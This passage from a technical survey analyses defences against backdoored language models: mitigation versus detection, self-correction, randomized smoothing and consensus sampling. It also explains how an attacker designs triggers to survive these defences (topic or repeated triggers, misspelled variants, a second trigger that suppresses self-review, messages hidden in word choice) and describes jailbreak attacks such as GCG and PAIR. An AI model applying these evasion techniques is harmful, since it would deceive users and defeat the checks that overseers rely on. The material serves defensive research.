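The strictest version of the definition measures dissimilarity by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is a very strict measure for long texts. Suppose a letter has $m$ places where either of two wordings would do. One clean model picks the first wording 50% of the time, and another picks it 60% of the time, independently at each place.

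| Places in the letter | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.98 |

No reader would care about the difference, but anyone who counts wordings in a letter with 500 such places can nearly always tell which model wrote it. To bring the distance below 0.01, the models would have to match to within about 0.05 of a percentage point at every place. The definition requires an even smaller distance, one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the security parameter grows. The Fourier method achieved this for classifiers, but nobody has found an equivalent for letters.

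The strict version, however, has the advantage of limiting the probability of harmful outputs without requiring the defender to list them. A prompt's unsafe set is the set of outputs that would count as harmful for that prompt. If the canonical distribution gives this set a probability of one in a million, the cleaned model gives it at most negligibly more. Kalai and colleagues use unsafe sets in the same way in a working algorithm. But a guarantee about single answers does not cover harm that an agent spreads over many actions.

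The strict version also rules out hidden messages. Each model that Eve might deliver has her key and message already fixed, and the cleaned answer has nearly the same distribution whichever one she delivers, so she can learn almost nothing from it about a message she put in. This protection depends on how the defender measures closeness. A natural relaxation would require only that no efficient test can distinguish cleaned answers from canonical ones, but hidden messages could survive it. Zamir's theorem shows that if the canonical model is the one Eve started from, no efficient test without the key can distinguish her coded replies from canonical answers.

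The defender can relax the requirement more safely for numbers, which can be rounded, than for text, which has no obvious scale on which to round. Suppose a cleaned prediction of someone's tax is always within \$10 of the canonical one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that random rounding then removes most of Eve's remaining influence. The defender adds a random amount between \$0 and \$1,000 and rounds down to a multiple of \$1,000. The cleaned and canonical predictions round to the same figure at least 99% of the time, but rounding can add an error of up to \$1,000.

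The nearest substitute is to compare meanings, so that two letters count as close if they make the same points. This would miss the card number in Eve's letter, because it is encoded in word choices that don't affect the meaning. The insecure file function poses a similar problem, since a one-line description of it would fit the secure version equally well, and the two programs might differ by a single check. A measure sensitive enough to tell them apart would also have to ignore thousands of harmless differences between clean programs.

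If the defender has a trusted model capable of the job, that model could reword Eve's letter, which would destroy a message encoded in the exact wording. But Eve could also encode the message in the content, for example in which of several equally good arguments the letter uses, and a faithful rewrite would preserve that choice.

### Mitigation without detection

Having many valid answers can also help the defender. Gluch and Goldwasser proved that it can make mitigation possible where detection is not, though in a different setting, where the attacker chooses inputs and has no part in training. In their game, an honest trainer draws samples, trains a model $f$ and gives a copy to the attacker, who then picks an input. In defence by detection, the defender must flag any input on which $f$ is wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may give a new answer, which must be valid unless the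 defender flags the input. In both cases, the defender may flag natural inputs only rarely.

For classification, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if the defender returns $f$'s answer together with the detector's flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if the defender compares its answer with $f$'s and flags the input when they differ. This works because only one answer is right, so at least one of two different answers is wrong, and the mitigator's seldom is. The second conversion fails when the prompt asks for a letter, because two good models hardly ever write the same one and the detector would flag almost everything.

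Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial cryptographic task to prove that mitigation can succeed where detection fails. Samples are the only source of digital signatures on a certain fixed message. An input of level $\ell$ contains a short proof that its writer knew $\ell$ different signatures, and the proof does not reveal them. A valid answer is a similar proof of level at least $\ell+\sqrt{\ell}$, so every answer can serve as a harder question. Natural inputs mostly have low levels, and half of them are encrypted.

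A model trained on $K$ samples cannot give valid answers much above level $K$. The attacker finds the model's limit by starting with an easy question and submitting each answer as the next question. If the limit is 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts a question that is too hard for the model.

A detector cannot tell this encrypted question from an ordinary one, but a mitigator can still answer it correctly by collecting on the order of $\sqrt K$ new samples, which provide enough signatures for a stronger proof. The encryption scheme allows computation on encrypted data, so the mitigator does not need to decrypt the question. The defender treats every input the same way and never learns which ones were attacks.

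For every $K$, this mitigation works against attackers whose number of samples is a vanishing fraction of $K$. Detection fails even if the detector may draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker only a constant number. The proof assumes three cryptographic tools:

- strongly unforgeable signatures;
- publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are the short proofs that reveal no signatures;
- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and lets the attacker decrypt the answers to some of its own questions, to check that the model really fails.

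Together these are a much stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Gluch and Goldwasser also note that the trainer could draw the extra samples in advance and keep them secret. The mitigator's advantage therefore comes from having samples the attacker has not seen, regardless of when they were drawn.

In a second task by Gluch and Goldwasser, the defender needs no secret. The levels now count steps of a long computation that nobody can speed up much by running parts in parallel. An input contains the state after $\ell$ steps and a proof that this state is correct, and a valid answer gives a state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on. A model published in advance has a limit, which the attacker finds as before. A defender who can compute after seeing the input continues from the state the attacker supplied.

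Circuit size, which is roughly running time, is the measure of resources here. If training has size $S$, the computation after training needs only size $\sqrt S\cdot\mathrm{poly}(n)$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem, and it withstands attackers of size $O(S)$. An attacker of size $\sqrt S\cdot S_E\cdot\mathrm{poly}(n)$ can defeat every model that a defender of size $O(S)$ can publish in advance, even one published with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. Here $S_E$ is the circuit size needed to run the model once. The proof again needs identity-based fully homomorphic encryption. It also assumes that suitable sequential computations exist and that their proofs can be updated one step at a time, which is called incrementally verifiable computation.

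They also prove a version of the signature result with slightly different bounds. The mitigator still needs on the order of $\sqrt K$ fresh samples, and the attacker may have up to $K/4$. Classification has no such gap, because a published flagging rule can include the later computation and flag any disagreement with the model.

Both results concern adversarial inputs to an honestly trained model, so they apply to backdoors only by analogy. Gluch and Goldwasser say that if the trainer may be malicious, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent even for classification. The analogy is also weak for the tasks where Eve's customers most need help, such as writing a letter or a program, because those usually have only a fallible grader, while a valid answer in the tasks studied comes with a mathematical proof. The defender in these results also builds on honest work, adding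 signatures to an honest collection or steps to a computation proved correct so far, but a customer who starts from Eve's model has no honest work to build on.

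## Does language have the structure that self-correction needs?

Self-correction needs a known source of inputs that the defender can sample, queries that each look like a typical input but together determine the answer, and a rule for combining the replies. It also has to tolerate the errors that any real model makes. Polynomials meet these requirements, but nobody knows whether language does. No answer seems to have appeared since Alam and Saalmann listed the question as open in April 2026. Prompts with one short correct answer are the fairest test, because their replies are easier to compare than free-form text such as letters.

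### Typical prompts

The methods for real-valued and yes-or-no features assume uniformly random inputs, which make little sense for text. Twenty words picked at random from a dictionary almost never form a sentence, so the defender would learn nothing about accuracy on real prompts by testing on such strings. Describing a text by its features doesn't help, because if 10,000 features record which words appear in an email, a uniformly random email contains about 5,000 different words.

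Language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Because the vocabulary is finite, real prompts occupy only scattered points in the space of these lists, and a random point between them corresponds to no text. This is a difficulty for a defender who tries to apply the methods for real numbers to these lists.

A log of past prompts is a more natural source of samples. Erata and colleagues mention that samples could follow any chosen distribution, as long as each one follows it individually, but they leave this setting to others. Applying it to a log of prompts probably gives the most sensible definition of random self-reducibility for language.

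### Queries that hide the question

Under that definition, each query must look like a random draw from the log, whatever the target is. If a tenant wants to know whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, the queries might be a request for a recipe, a question about football and a request for help with a spreadsheet. Together, the replies would have to answer the tenant's question.

The calculator example works this way. Each query is a random sum, and only the relation between the queries contains any information about the target. Erata and colleagues describe a use for this called instance hiding. A weak device sends one query to each of two powerful devices that do not communicate, then combines their replies to get the answer without revealing the input to either. If legal questions had a two-query reduction, the tenant could get advice from two chatbots without revealing to either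 that the question was about a lease.

Ordinary prompts are related mainly through subject matter. The prompts whose answers bear on a question about a lease nearly all mention leases, contracts or tenants, so they are not typical of the log. This inference is unproven and may be wrong for some kinds of question, since modular addition would also look unpromising to someone who had never seen the self-correction trick.

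A hard problem can still be randomly self-reducible. *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (2020) cites Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan, who found such a problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into this one. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes reductions to random queries for arbitrary Boolean functions, but the queries may go to a different function from the original.

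Such results can't be used to clean Eve's model because they change the function, and a defender can correct only a function that the model already computes well on random inputs. The standard construction extends a function of bits to a polynomial over a finite field and then uses the line method. For example, the AND of two bits becomes $x_1x_2$. A line through the input $(1,1)$ might pass through $(3,8)$, where the polynomial equals 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The training data for a model with yes-or-no features contains no feature with the value 3, so there is no reason to expect the model to return 2.

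### Combining the replies

For a polynomial, the defender combines the replies with a short calculation, without Eve's help. No comparable formula exists for sentences. A trusted language model could combine the replies, but a model good enough to do that may also be good enough to answer the original question.

The number of queries also matters. If a model is wrong on 5% of typical prompts and a method needs nine correct replies, all nine are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure and voting will work. With ten queries, this lower bound falls to 50%, and voting is no longer guaranteed to work.

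Small errors also grow when the inputs are real numbers. To give a corrected answer within $\delta$, the linear method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needs a model accurate to within $\delta/20n$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. Ten tokens with 1,000 numbers each give $n=10{,}000$, so the model must be accurate to within $\delta/200{,}000$, and real prompts are far longer. If the output is a probability and $\delta$ is 0.1, the model's error must be below 0.0000005 on nearly all of these ten-token inputs. Many language models use a 16-bit number format whose values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding alone can cause an error thousands of times larger than this limit.

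For a polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 dimensions, the factor $(nd^2)^d$ is about $7\times10^{11}$, or about $1.5\times10^{18}$ with the constants from the proof. There is also no reason to think that a language model's correct answers are close to a cubic polynomial.

Erata and colleagues define an approximate reduction, in which the equation may fail on a small fraction of inputs. This looser definition might suit language better, and it is good enough for correcting accidental bugs. It may not stop a backdoor, though, because Eve's customers choose their own prompts and could choose them from the inputs where the equation fails.

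### Arithmetic inside a prompt

Some prompts do have the right structure. Suppose a customer asks Eve's assistant for 595 + 1431 modulo 10,007. The defender draws two random numbers, 8,120 and 3,333, and asks two other questions:

| Question, modulo 10,007 | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| 8,715 + 4,764 | 3,472 |
| 8,120 + 3,333 | 1,446 |

Subtracting the second reply from the first gives 2,026, the answer to the original question. As with the calculator, Eve cannot target this customer's sum.

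For this to work in a language model, the defender has to ask each question in a separate conversation, so that earlier queries can't affect the answer. The defender also has to copy the numbers into a fixed wording of their own, since the customer's wording might contain the trigger. If the defender's wording happened to set off the backdoor, the model would get random sums wrong too and fail the accuracy test. The guarantee therefore holds only because the defender discards everything in the prompt except the numbers.

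The practical gain is small, because a few lines of trusted code could compute the whole sum. Self-correction is worth more when combining the replies is much easier than the task. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* gives the example of the discrete logarithm, where the task is to find the exponent $a$ when $x=g^a$ modulo a prime. The defender asks for the logarithm of $xg^r$, with $r$ random, and subtracts $r$ from the reply. This single query has the same distribution for every $x$. Raising $g$ to a power is much easier than finding the exponent. Even here, the defender could simply check Eve's reply by computing $g^a$.

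### Unrelated facts

Recall of facts is at the other extreme. A model could give the birth years of a million people, where each year is equally likely to be any of 100 and is independent of the others. If Eve changes one person's year, her model is still 99.9999% accurate.

The defender can ask about everyone else, but the replies give no information about this person, and a query about this person returns Eve's answer. However many queries the defender makes, a guess at the true year has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The example has the same structure as the random-label function for which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that queries are no better than random samples. A reference book would give the true year, but a defender who had one would not need Eve's model to look up birth years.

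Real facts are more connected than this. A defender could work out a writer's birth year by asking when their first novel came out and how old they were at the time. But both questions name the writer, so Eve can make the name the trigger and have the model give consistent false answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. Connections between facts let a defender catch a careless attacker, but random self-reducibility would require connections between this writer and prompts about unrelated things.

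### Paraphrases, subquestions and votes

Several common techniques look like self-correction because they also replace one query with many. One is to paraphrase the question and take the most common answer. Each paraphrase has the same content as the original, so none of them is a typical prompt. A backdoor triggered by the topic survives every faithful paraphrase, and Eve can corrupt all the phrasings of one question without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Paraphrasing may still remove a trigger that is an odd word or a distinctive style.

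Even superficial triggers, such as emojis, can survive paraphrasing. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested paraphrasing on models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. With an emoji as the trigger, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears) was still 94.92%. Instructing the paraphraser to delete emojis would presumably help, but the defender would have to know to delete them.

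Splitting a question into subquestions resembles a different property, downward self-reducibility. *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* defines it as being able to compute a function on any input from its values on shorter inputs. The definition doesn't require the shorter inputs to be random, and it assumes their answers are correct. In practice, the chance of an error grows with the number of subquestions. If each of ten subquestions has an independent 95% chance of a correct answer, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time.

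Splitting a prompt might disable a trigger that depends on two distant passages, because the passages could end up in different pieces. But if the trigger is a company's name, every subquestion about the company contains it. An attacker who expects a defender to split prompts can choose a trigger that fits inside one piece.

A third technique is to sample several chains of reasoning from the model and vote on the final answers. The model's output varies between samples, but the prompt stays the same, including the trigger. Voting amplifies whatever the model does most often. If the planted answer appears in 70% of independent samples, it wins a majority of 21 samples 97% of the time. Voting helps only if the backdoor fires less than half the time, and Eve can measure how often it fires before she delivers the model.

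### Learned reductions

People have found most known reductions by hand, so some useful ones for language may have gone unnoticed. Bitween, search software by Erata and colleagues, multiplies a function's values to form candidate terms and uses regression to find a short equation that links them. A computer algebra system then checks the equation. Without language-model agents to propose new kinds of query, the software found reductions for only 43 of its 80 test functions. The agents also succeeded on all 17 functions in another set, which involved objects such as matrices and quaternions.

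One of the agents' equations is for the remainder function, $f(x)=x \bmod n$:

$$f(x+y)=f\big(f(x)+f(y)\big).$$

The outer query always has the same remainder as the target, so Eve could corrupt it. A defender should do that step independently, by subtracting $n$ if the sum is too large.

The software also found an equation for softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. For two scores, the equation is $f(x+r,y+r)=f(x,y)$. The formal definition requires a new query to be uniformly random, but this one is not, because adding $r$ to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. If Eve corrupted every pair with a particular difference, no choice of $r$ would avoid the error for those pairs.

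The search relies on values that it can add and multiply, and on algebra to check the result. Agents could also propose reductions for text tasks, but a defender could test these only on examples, which would miss rare exceptions that Eve might exploit. And as Erata and colleagues say, failing to find a reduction does not prove that none exists.

Learned reductions may be more useful for the code Eve's assistant writes than for the assistant itself. If a program is supposed to compute a function with a known reduction, and is right on most inputs, the defender can correct its results on the rest. This would protect only the values the program returns, and would not stop it from sending files to Eve.

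### Asking the model to check itself

In research on language models, "self-correction" usually means that a model notices and fixes its own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) measured this by inserting errors into models' own reasoning and letting the models continue. All the models recovered in some cases, but success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding the reasoning model R1. The drop was 78.1 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 for larger ones. Newer models probably recover more often.

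Even if the model were better at reviewing its own answers, the review would not defend against Eve, because she supplied the model. A review prompt normally includes the original question, and therefore the trigger, so Eve can train the model to approve its planted answers whenever the trigger is present. In mathematical self-correction, the defender never shows the model the target or relies on its judgement.

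The defender could show the model only its answer, without the question. If the trigger was in the question, the model might then behave normally and point out a security hole it had written. But Eve can anticipate this by putting a second trigger in her planted answers, such as an unusual variable name, that stops the model from reporting the hole. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead tries to train a backdoored model to recognize its own backdoor, but this requires finding the backdoor, which oblivious mitigation is meant to make unnecessary.

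## Can random changes to a prompt disarm a trigger?

Randomized smoothing, unlike self-correction, keeps all its queries close to the original input. It requires only that small changes to an input rarely change the right answer. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

### Adding noise to an image

The defender adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, asks the model for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. Alam and Saalmann state a 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. If $p>1/2$, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within a distance

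$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This distance is the certified radius. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. Take a 200-by-200 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker could turn one black pixel white, or change all 40,000 pixels by 0.005, and the label would stay the same.

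The theorem holds because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves all the noisy copies by $r$. This lowers $p$ the most when the boundary between the model's two labels is flat and perpendicular to the move. Even then, $p$ falls only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $r<R$. In the example, a move of 1 could reduce $p$ from 99% to 63%, so the label would still win the vote.

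The defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. A higher noise level $\sigma$ increases the radius directly, but it also obscures the image, which pushes $p$ towards 1/2. With unlimited noise, the smoothed classifier would give every image the same label.

Smoothing disarms a backdoor if the trigger moves an input by less than $R$ and the smoothed classifier labels the original input correctly. Smoothing works well against a backdoor that affects only isolated points, because the noisy copies almost always miss them.

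### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same for inputs near a given one, but that answer may be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that Eve can therefore defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs near a target.

Suppose the tax model uses 20 features, each spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the defender adds noise with $\sigma=0.05$. Eve picks a target near the middle of the range and makes her model return "honest" for every filing within 0.3 of it. Only about one in a trillion of all possible filings are that close, but about 98% of the target's noisy copies are. The defender therefore gets Eve's answer, with a certificate that it stays the same for any filing within about 0.1 of the target.

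Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. If the defender doubles $\sigma$ to 0.1, Eve can widen the ball to 0.5. About 80% of the noisy copies then fall inside, and the ball still contains only one filing in 40 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data, without touching the training algorithm.

### Deleting words

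Text has no pixels, so a defender can't blur it like an image. The defender could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words, but Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *TextGuard* that this gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts trigger words. Defences for text therefore make randomly altered copies of the text by deleting words, masking them (putting a blank in their place) or replacing them.

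Suppose the defender makes random copies of a prompt, keeping each word with probability 0.3, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. A one-word trigger survives in 30% of copies on average, so the vote is usually clean. With 21 copies, the trigger survives in a majority only 2.6% of the time, and with more copies the risk soon becomes negligible.

This method also has a certificate. If an attacker adds one word to a prompt, the word is missing from 70% of copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original prompt. A label that received a share $p$ of the original copies therefore receives at least $0.7p$ of the new ones, so it keeps its majority if $p$ was above about 72%. If the attacker adds two words, both are missing from only 49% of copies. That is less than a majority, so no certificate of this kind is possible even if $p$ was 100%.

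Eve can exploit this by repeating the trigger word. If it appears five times, at least one copy survives with probability $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, and she wins the vote easily. The defender would have to keep fewer than 13% of the words to bring that figure below half. A trigger that requires two different words is easier to disarm, since both survive only 9% of the time, so Eve would rather train her model to react to any one of several words.

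Deletion also damages the request. Consider this one, which has 40 words:

> Please write a polite letter to my landlord explaining that the boiler has been broken since Monday, that my baby is ill, and that I will withhold no rent but expect a repair within three days under our current lease.

A typical copy keeps about 12 of them:

> write my landlord that boiler Monday baby I withhold rent days lease

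The copy has lost the word "no", so a model that answered it might threaten to withhold the rent. A classifier that only had to identify the subject of the request would handle either version easily. Heavy deletion therefore suits classification much better than writing.

### Triggers that survive random edits

If the trigger is the topic of housing, the letter already contains five trigger words: "landlord", "boiler", "rent", "repair" and "lease". At least one of them remains in 83% of copies, the same as if Eve had repeated a single word five times. If the model can still write the letter after an edit, it can also recognise the topic.

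Style triggers pose a similar problem, because a formal or old-fashioned style can show in nearly every word. Syntactic triggers are easier to disrupt, because deleting words often breaks the sentence structure, but replacing words with synonyms leaves it intact.

A date has no synonym, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. Deleting the date might disarm the trigger, but the model would then give wrong answers to questions that depend on it. The date may also appear in instructions that the defender does not randomise, or the model may infer it from events mentioned in the prompt.

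### Methods tested on backdoors

Researchers have tested voting as a defence against backdoors mostly in text classifiers whose training the defender controls. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) votes over random versions of each input. It replaces words with synonyms, both in the training data and in each new text, with probabilities that depend on how similar the synonyms' meanings are. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely label over these versions. If that label is far enough ahead of the runner-up, a statistical test certifies that a sufficiently small trigger could not have changed the result.

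Replacing words with synonyms works poorly against a nonsense trigger, because a nonsense word has no synonyms. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "I loved cf every minute of this film" becomes "I enjoyed cf every moment of this movie", which still contains the trigger "cf". A defender can also smooth the model by adding noise to its weights, which does not require the poisoned training data. The certificates still cover only small edits to the text.

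Pei and colleagues sort the vocabulary into $m$ groups with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same word. They train one classifier per group, on texts that contain only that group's words, and the classifiers vote on each new text. A one-word trigger belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one classifier, however many training examples contain it.

A trigger of $t$ words can corrupt at most $t$ classifiers, and each one that switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. A 6–1 result is therefore safe against any trigger of up to two words. Pei and colleagues also sort the words within each group into a fixed order, so a trigger that only rearranges the sentence has no effect.

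They tested this on a set of offensive and inoffensive posts, with seven groups and an attacker who had poisoned 10% of the training examples:

| Words in the trigger | Accuracy with no defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.3% |

The guarantee is real but expensive. The posts average 14 words, so each classifier sees about two of them.

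Pei and colleagues also built a version without the certificate, in which each classifier reads the whole new text. Accuracy on posts without a trigger rose to about 91%. The attack success rate was 12% when the attacker inserted a word and 44% when the attacker rewrote posts in a particular syntax. That rate reached 61% when the attacker poisoned 30% of the data. The syntactic attack used a text generator that could add and remove other words, so even the certified version would give no guarantee against it.

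An earlier design, DPA, divides up whole training examples instead of words. Poisoning 1% of the posts affects 58 examples, each of which could corrupt a different classifier, so Pei and colleagues calculate that DPA would need at least 116 classifiers for a useful guarantee. DPA can still work in practice without such a guarantee. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several defences against attackers who leave the labels of poisoned examples correct, and a variant of DPA worked best. Its main drawback was having to train many models.

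A customer who buys Eve's finished model cannot use methods that depend on controlling the training, but can still randomise prompts. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested this on a backdoored question-answering model with 8 billion parameters by deleting between 5% and 20% of the tokens in each question. When less than 10% of the tokens were deleted, the attack success rate mostly stayed above 90%, roughly as expected for a one-token trigger. Deleting 10% or more reduced even a clean model's rate of acceptable answers from about 85% to less than 70%.

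The experiment used one altered copy of each prompt, but a vote across several copies would not have helped. If the trigger survives in 90% of copies, Eve wins nearly every vote. The defender would have to delete more than half of the tokens to remove a one-token trigger from most copies, and answer quality had already fallen sharply when a tenth were deleted.

### Methods tested only on jailbreaks

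Most smoothing methods for models that write text are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be a simple program or another model, decides whether each response is a successful jailbreak. The defence then returns one of the responses that match the majority verdict.

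GCG is an attack that adds a string of nonsense to a harmful request. In tests without the defense, it succeeded 98% of the time on the model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Using more than six copies of the prompt, with enough random changes to each, reduced both rates to below 1%.

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for strings that are $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the string change. Their experiments show that the strings are fragile, which makes sense for a jailbreak because the attacker has to search for a string that works on somebody else's model. But Eve trains the model herself, so she can include misspelled and incomplete versions of her trigger in the training data to make it work even after many characters have changed. Voting would then help her, because it amplifies whatever the model does most often.

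*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the meaning, which do less damage to ordinary requests. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two ideas, first garbling each copy and then repairing it with an operation such as paraphrasing or translation. They compared the methods on Vicuna against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes persuasive jailbreaks:

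| Defence | Success of ready-made jailbreaks | Success of jailbreaks aimed at the defence | Accuracy on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 22% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

The figures for the last two methods come from versions that learn which rewriting operation suits each prompt. The repairs preserve much more of the model's usefulness than random characters do, but restoring a prompt's meaning also restores a trigger that depends on meaning.

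Lin and colleagues also prove a general bound for voting. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single copy leads to a safe response. A vote over $N$ copies is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}.$$

For a 1% risk of failure, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.98 with ten copies, or 0.65 with a hundred. The paper calls the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 0.79 is enough with ten copies.

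The larger problem is that a defender can't measure $\alpha$ for an unknown trigger. Lin and colleagues assume that it rises at some minimum rate as the defence changes more of the prompt. That assumption fails for a topic trigger, which may keep working until the prompt no longer makes sense.

Their method would be useless against most backdoors because, if the vote finds a request acceptable, it sends the original prompt to the model and returns that response. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, where the only danger is that the model will comply with a harmful request. But when one of Eve's customers asks for a function that returns files from a shared folder, the request is harmless and every copy gets a helpful response. Eve's model then receives the original prompt with the trigger intact. Robey and colleagues describe a variant of their own method that also answers from the original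 prompt, because doing so improves the quality of ordinary answers.

### Voting on long answers

Since ten copies of the request to the landlord would produce ten different letters, the defender has to decide what the vote is about.

The judge reduces each response to a yes or a no, and the guarantee covers only that verdict. A judge that looks for refusals won't detect a security hole. If it approves every program that Eve's model writes, the defence picks one at random, so the user gets a program with the planted hole as often as the trigger survives, which is 30% of the time for the single trigger word and 83% for the repeated one. Random edits can also cause the judge to make mistakes. Robey and colleagues found that models often replied to heavily altered prompts by saying that the words were unrelated, and several common judges count such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

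Another option is to group the responses by meaning and return one from the largest group. The guarantee then covers at most the meaning of the response, and only if the grouping is reliable. The secure and insecure versions of the file function would probably end up in the same group. A finer grouping might separate them, but it would also split up the clean responses. Suppose the trigger survives in 30% of copies and always produces Eve's program, while the other 70% of responses divide evenly into four groups. Each clean group has only 17.5% of the votes, so the defender returns Eve's program. The defender could require a majority, but would then have to abstain here, even though most of the responses were clean.

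These problems don't arise when the model has to reply with a number, a yes or no, or one of several fixed options. The certificate then applies in full, as it does to a classifier. Random edits still reduce accuracy, however. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9% when Robey and colleagues used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters.

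The defender could try to write a long answer one token at a time, holding a vote on each. But a program of 500 tokens needs 500 votes. If each vote has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token is 39%, and a single wrong token can be enough to create a security hole.

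## Can several models be combined so that one backdoored model does no harm?

Randomized smoothing sends every altered copy of a prompt to the same suspect model. A defender who has models from several suppliers can compare them instead. If the defender picks one of three models at random for each prompt and one of them has a backdoor, a triggered prompt still gets the planted answer a third of the time. Voting doesn't work for open-ended requests, but the defender can compute the probability that each model gives to a particular text to check whether the other models might have written it too. Kalai and colleagues used this idea in a defence called consensus sampling, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026.

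### The algorithm

The defender has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe on the prompt in question, without knowing which. For that prompt, $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the output $y$. The defender also chooses a maximum number of rounds, $R$. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an output $y$.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
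3. Return $y$ with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all $k$.

If all $R$ rounds fail, the defender abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose two of the models are honest coding assistants and the third is Eve's, so $k=3$ and $s=2$. On a triggered prompt, the models might give these probabilities to two short programs:

| Program | Honest model 1 | Honest model 2 | Eve's model | Chance of acceptance |
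|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 3% | 1% | 75% |
| Flawed | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 90% | About 1 in 300,000 |

Eve's model often proposes the flawed program, but the defender almost never accepts it. Eve could raise the program's chance of acceptance by making her model assign it a lower probability, but the model would then propose it less often, and the two effects cancel.

### Why the risk stays low

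The proof depends on this cancellation. Let $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$ be the $k$ probabilities in increasing order. The chance that a round proposes $y$ is the mean of all $k$ probabilities, which is also the denominator of the acceptance ratio. A round therefore returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_i(y)\cdot\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_i(y)}=\frac1s\sum_{i\le s}p_{(i)}(y).$$

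Now let $U$ be the unsafe set, and let $S$ be the $s$ models least likely to produce an output in $U$. For every $y$, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from the models in $S$. Adding this up over all $y$ in $U$ shows that one round returns an unsafe output with a probability no greater than the average risk of the models in $S$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so

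$$\Pr[\text{unsafe output}]\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).$$

The argument doesn't depend on what $U$ contains, so the bound holds for every unsafe set at once. This mitigation is oblivious because the defender doesn't have to list the harmful outputs, look for a trigger or work out which models are safe. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so the defence would work even if every model had a backdoor, as long as their triggers were different enough that at least $s$ models behaved safely on any given prompt.

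Kalai and colleagues expect the method to help more with backdoors than with jailbreaks. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than $k-s$ models (two of the three in this example). Some jailbreaks work on many models, whoever trained them, so they can make all $k$ models unsafe.

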